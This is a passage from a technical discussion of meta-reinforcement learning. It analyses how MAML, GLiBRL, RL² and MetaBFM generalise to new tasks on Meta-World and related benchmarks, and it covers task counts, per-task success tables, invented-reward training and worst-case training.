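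This is consistent with the theory. A bound of order 1/√m would shrink by a factor of 2.1 between 10 and 45 tasks, but it limits only the gap between training and test performance. If a policy learns its training tasks less well as their number grows, test success can stay flat while the gap shrinks. In the same paper, a multi-task agent's success fell as the number of kinds of task increased, which McLean and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of its network. MAML solved only about a quarter of its training tasks in 2019, so its main difficulty may have been learning those tasks at all.

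Differences between test tasks add further uncertainty. Even for a policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality allows the average success rate on five randomly drawn kinds of task to exceed the true average by up to 55 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is 39 points for ten kinds and 18 for 45, so a real improvement of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

It is also unclear what m should be. One recent study uses a version of ML45 with 100 goals for each of the 45 kinds of task, which makes 4,500 tasks. Suppose that kind and goal each contribute a variance of 1 between tasks. The average over these 4,500 tasks has a variance of 1/45 + 1/4,500 = 0.0224, while 4,500 independent tasks would give 2/4,500 = 0.0004. The whole set therefore estimates the environment's average only about as well as 89 independent tasks would. Additional goals barely help with new kinds of task,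 just as new combinations of the same 64 classes add little in miniImageNet.

Additional kinds of task may not help either if they have little to do with the test tasks, as Liu's theorem on weakly related tasks suggests. In McLean and colleagues' experiments, 35 more kinds were not enough to improve MAML noticeably with standard networks and training. This does not mean that the number of tasks is unimportant, and the result does not apply to parametric variation. When Rimon and colleagues varied only the goal's position on a half-circle, 40 training tasks were enough for near-optimal returns.

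### MAML's success on individual tasks

An average over five kinds of task can hide large differences between them. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025), a small study, reports MAML's final success rate for each task.

| Training task | Success (%) | Held-out task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 80 | Close door | 42 |
| Close drawer | 55 | Sweep into hole | 20 |
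| Press button | 30 | Open drawer | 4 |
| Sweep | 25 | Place on shelf | 0 |
| Insert peg | 5 | Pull lever | 0 |
| Basketball | 5 | | |
| Reach | 3 | | |
| Open window | 0 | | |

The overall figures are 21.0% on the training tasks and 13.2% on the held-out ones. ML10 has ten kinds of training task, but Atamuradov lists only eight, which average 25.4%. The 21.0% figure would be correct for all ten if the two missing kinds averaged about 3%.

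Closing a door and sweeping account for 12.4 of the 13.2 points on the held-out tasks. Atamuradov attributes these successes to the similar training tasks of opening a door and sweeping. But sharing an object with a training task is not enough, since MAML closed the drawer in 55% of attempts during training but opened it in only 4% at test time. The type of movement may matter more, since a robot can close both a door and a drawer by pushing but has to pull a drawer open.

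The gap of 7.8 points is weak evidence that MAML generalises poorly, because success varies widely between tasks. Calculated from the table, the standard error due to the choice of tasks is about 8 points for the held-out average and 10 for the training average. Atamuradov also reports no repeated runs, and training used about 9 million steps, less than half the 20 million in You and Kurniawati's ML10 experiments.

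The changes during training are more informative, because the tasks stay the same over time. At first, success was higher on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks. Success on the training tasks then kept rising, while success on the held-out tasks levelled off and declined slightly. Stopping earlier might therefore have produced a better initialisation for new tasks, but choosing when to stop would require a separate set of validation tasks.

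On drawer opening and shelf placing, the first gradient step raised the return, but later steps added little or lowered it. Door closing continued to improve over three steps. Training had used only one step, so it had not prepared the initialisation for a second or third. On shelf placing, the success rate stayed at 0% even though the return rose.

### Scores without a gradient step

The researchers You and Kurniawati compared MAML with newer methods on ML10 and ML45. Their method, GLiBRL, predicts the next state and the reward as weighted sums of learned features, with weights that describe the task. It updates its estimate of these weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and the policy takes this estimate as input.

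The table gives the average rank (1 is best) of four of the seven methods on the ML10 test tasks over the course of training. ECET adapts with a transformer.

| Held-out task | MAML | GLiBRL | ECET | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close door | 2.19 | 1.48 | 4.38 | 3.62 |
| Open drawer | 2.90 | 1.76 | 4.10 | 1.62 |
| Pull lever | 2.57 | 3.38 | 1.71 | 3.52 |
| Place on shelf | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
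| Sweep into hole | 2.14 | 4.43 | 1.38 | 5.29 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.54 | 3.10 |

MAML has the best average rank even though it is not first on any task, because it never does very badly. GLiBRL can still have a higher overall success rate because ranks ignore the size of the differences. On ML45, GLiBRL also has the better average rank, 2.32 compared with MAML's 2.48.

However, this comparison does not test how well MAML adapts. You and Kurniawati allowed no gradient updates on the test tasks, so MAML's scores come from the unadapted initialisation, while GLiBRL and RL² could still use what they observed during an episode. MAML's good average rank suggests that its initial policy contains some generally useful behaviour, such as moving towards objects.

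Success rates were still modest. In an earlier version of the paper, GLiBRL's highest test success rate during training was 25% on ML10 and 45% on ML45. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best point in training was chosen using results on the test tasks. Some of the competing results, including ECET's, come from another paper, so differences in set-up may also affect the ranking.

### Varying layouts and rewards separately

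Different kinds of task in Meta-World differ in many ways at once. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler problem to vary the number of environments and the number of reward functions independently. The agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and has to find the cell with the highest reward. A hidden permutation scrambles the positions it observes, so its apparent position jumps when it moves to a neighbouring cell. There are about 6 × 10¹²⁰ permutations, far too many to memorise.

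A version of RL² improved on held-out tasks when Grigsby and colleagues added either permutations or reward functions, but closing the gap between training and held-out tasks required a varied mixture of both. A large m is therefore not enough to close this gap if the tasks differ in only one respect.

In an experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, agents trained on 10,000 bodies with different proportions, joints and friction, but were always rewarded for walking forward. An ordinary meta-learner with memory could still walk on new bodies, but it failed to follow the new reward when that reward was for crouching, walking while crouched or walking backwards. It had learned to infer what body it had from experience, but because the reward function never changed, training did not require it to infer the goal.

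Another test excluded part of a parameter's range from training. The agent had to reach a hidden goal on a circle while an unknown wind pushed it off course. It trained on goals from three quarters of the circle and was tested on goals from the remaining quarter. Although this is parametric variation, the ordinary meta-learner did much worse on these goals than on new goals from the three familiar quarters. New parameter values are therefore easy only within the range that training has covered.

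### Practising on invented rewards

Grigsby and colleagues' remedy, MetaBFM, adds training on reward functions that nobody has specified. It learns a set of features φ(s) for each state s and treats every weighted sum φ(s)·z as a possible reward, where z is a vector of weights. During training, it draws many vectors z and learns a policy for each. On a new task, it estimates z by regressing the observed rewards on the features, then follows the policy for that z without changing the network's own weights.

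A simplified example, which is not from the paper, shows why this can work outside the training range. Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance to a goal g in the plane. Expanding the square gives

−|s − g|² = 2g₁s₁ + 2g₂s₂ − |s|² − |g|²

The reward is a weighted sum of four features: s₁, s₂, |s|² and 1. Rewards from four positions that do not all lie on one circle or line determine the weights exactly, wherever the goal is. The agent must also be able to reach the goal, so it has to practise on invented rewards in the region around the goal.

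MetaBFM can infer z, follow supplied rewards like an ordinary meta-learner, or explore. When it inferred z, it did much better than the ordinary meta-learner on goals in the excluded quarter of the circle, and it kept improving for more than 20 episodes although it had trained on sequences of only three. It also learned the new crouching and backward-walking tasks. Following the supplied rewards worked better for forward walking, so a user has to choose the right mode for each task.

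MetaBFM's results on Meta-World depended on how the tasks varied. It succeeded almost every time on six ML1 tasks, where only positions change. On ML45, it matched an ordinary meta-learner on the 45 training kinds of task but failed on all five held-out kinds, whether it followed the rewards directly or inferred z. When it inferred z, its success rate stayed near zero at every setting tested.

To find out why, Grigsby and colleagues gave all 50 kinds of task a new reward for moving the gripper to a hidden target near places the agent had visited while exploring. Inferring z now worked, and success kept rising well beyond the two episodes used in training, while the other modes stayed near chance. The agent could therefore infer an unfamiliar reward when it already had the necessary behaviour. It probably failed on the held-out kinds of task because it had never learned movements such as locking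 a door. The Meta-World results come from a single training run, but near-zero success on five tasks is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The imaginary tasks that Rimon and colleagues added to VariBAD are similarly limited, because they fill gaps between known goals and do not introduce new kinds of task.

### Training on a wider range of dynamics

When the physical conditions may change, a designer can vary them during training. Grigsby and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that had to imitate recorded human movements. The table gives the average error in joint position, where lower is better.

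| Training | Familiar conditions | Conditions outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with learned inference of the conditions | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Training under varied conditions reduced the error in unfamiliar conditions by 22%, but increased it in familiar ones, because a policy that can't identify the current conditions has to compromise between them. Letting the robot infer the conditions from its recent movements removed most of this increase. This helped less in unfamiliar conditions, where most of the improvement came from the varied training.

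### Gradient steps, memory and fine-tuning

Beck and colleagues expect gradient steps to handle unfamiliar tasks better than a learned memory does, but a gradient step helps only if the agent's first trajectories contain a useful signal. Suppose that an agent receives a reward only at the goal, and that each of its 20 exploratory trajectories has a 10% chance of reaching it. There is a 12% chance that none does, in which case the estimated gradient is zero and the policy does not change. If an unfamiliar goal lowers the chance per trajectory to 1%, the agent learns nothing in 82% of cases. An agent with memory can remember where it found no reward and search elsewhere, if training has taught it to.

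Memory-based agents have a different weakness, which is that they may misidentify the task. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, bound the resulting error for agents that infer a description of the task from past data. If the inferred description leads to an error of at most ε_R in the predicted rewards and ε_P in the predicted transitions, these errors add at most

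ε_R/(1 − γ) + γR·ε_P/(1 − γ)²

to the error in the predicted return, where γ is the discount factor and R the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, a reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to a return that cannot exceed 100. A transition error of 0.01 can add 99. The bound is a worst case, but it shows how small mistakes about the dynamics can build up over a long episode. Nakhaei and colleagues therefore train the description to predict several steps ahead, and report that this significantly improves performance on new tasks.

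No experiment described here shows which approach performs better under a shift. The 2019 advantage for MAML disappeared with better-scaled rewards, and the ML10 ranking leaves out MAML's gradient steps. The studies of the walker and the excluded goals compare memory-based methods without including MAML.

The comparison with fine-tuning is also incomplete. Finn and colleagues' original paper tested MAML on simulated running robots whose target speed or direction varied. MAML adapted much better than a policy pre-trained on all the tasks together, which sometimes did worse than random starting parameters. If half the tasks reward running forward and half reward running backward, the rewards largely cancel in joint pre-training, so the policy learns little about running in either direction. But the new tasks came from the same range as the training tasks. On image tasks, pre-training followed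 by fine-tuning did better than MAML when the new tasks differed more from the training tasks, especially with plenty of adaptation data. McLean and colleagues' multi-task results can't show whether the same is true for robot tasks, because they measure success only on the training tasks.

### Training for the worst tasks

Task-robust MAML improves performance on the worst group of training tasks instead of the average. In reinforcement learning, "worst" needs a careful definition because the best possible return differs between tasks. Suppose a robot loses one point per second until it reaches its goal. It reaches a distant goal in ten seconds, which is as fast as possible, but takes five seconds to reach a near goal that it could reach in one second. A method that maximises the worst return puts all its weight on the distant goal, where the return is −10 and can't be improved. Measuring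 the shortfall from the best possible return gives 0 for the distant goal and 4 for the near one, so training focuses on the near goal, where it can help. Meta-World's original rewards would have caused the same problem because their scales differed between tasks.

Worst-case training can protect against a change in how often familiar tasks occur, such as when slippery floors or distant goals become more common. It can't teach behaviour that none of the training tasks requires. For example, a robust version of the walker would have trained more on its most difficult bodies, but still only with the reward for walking forward.
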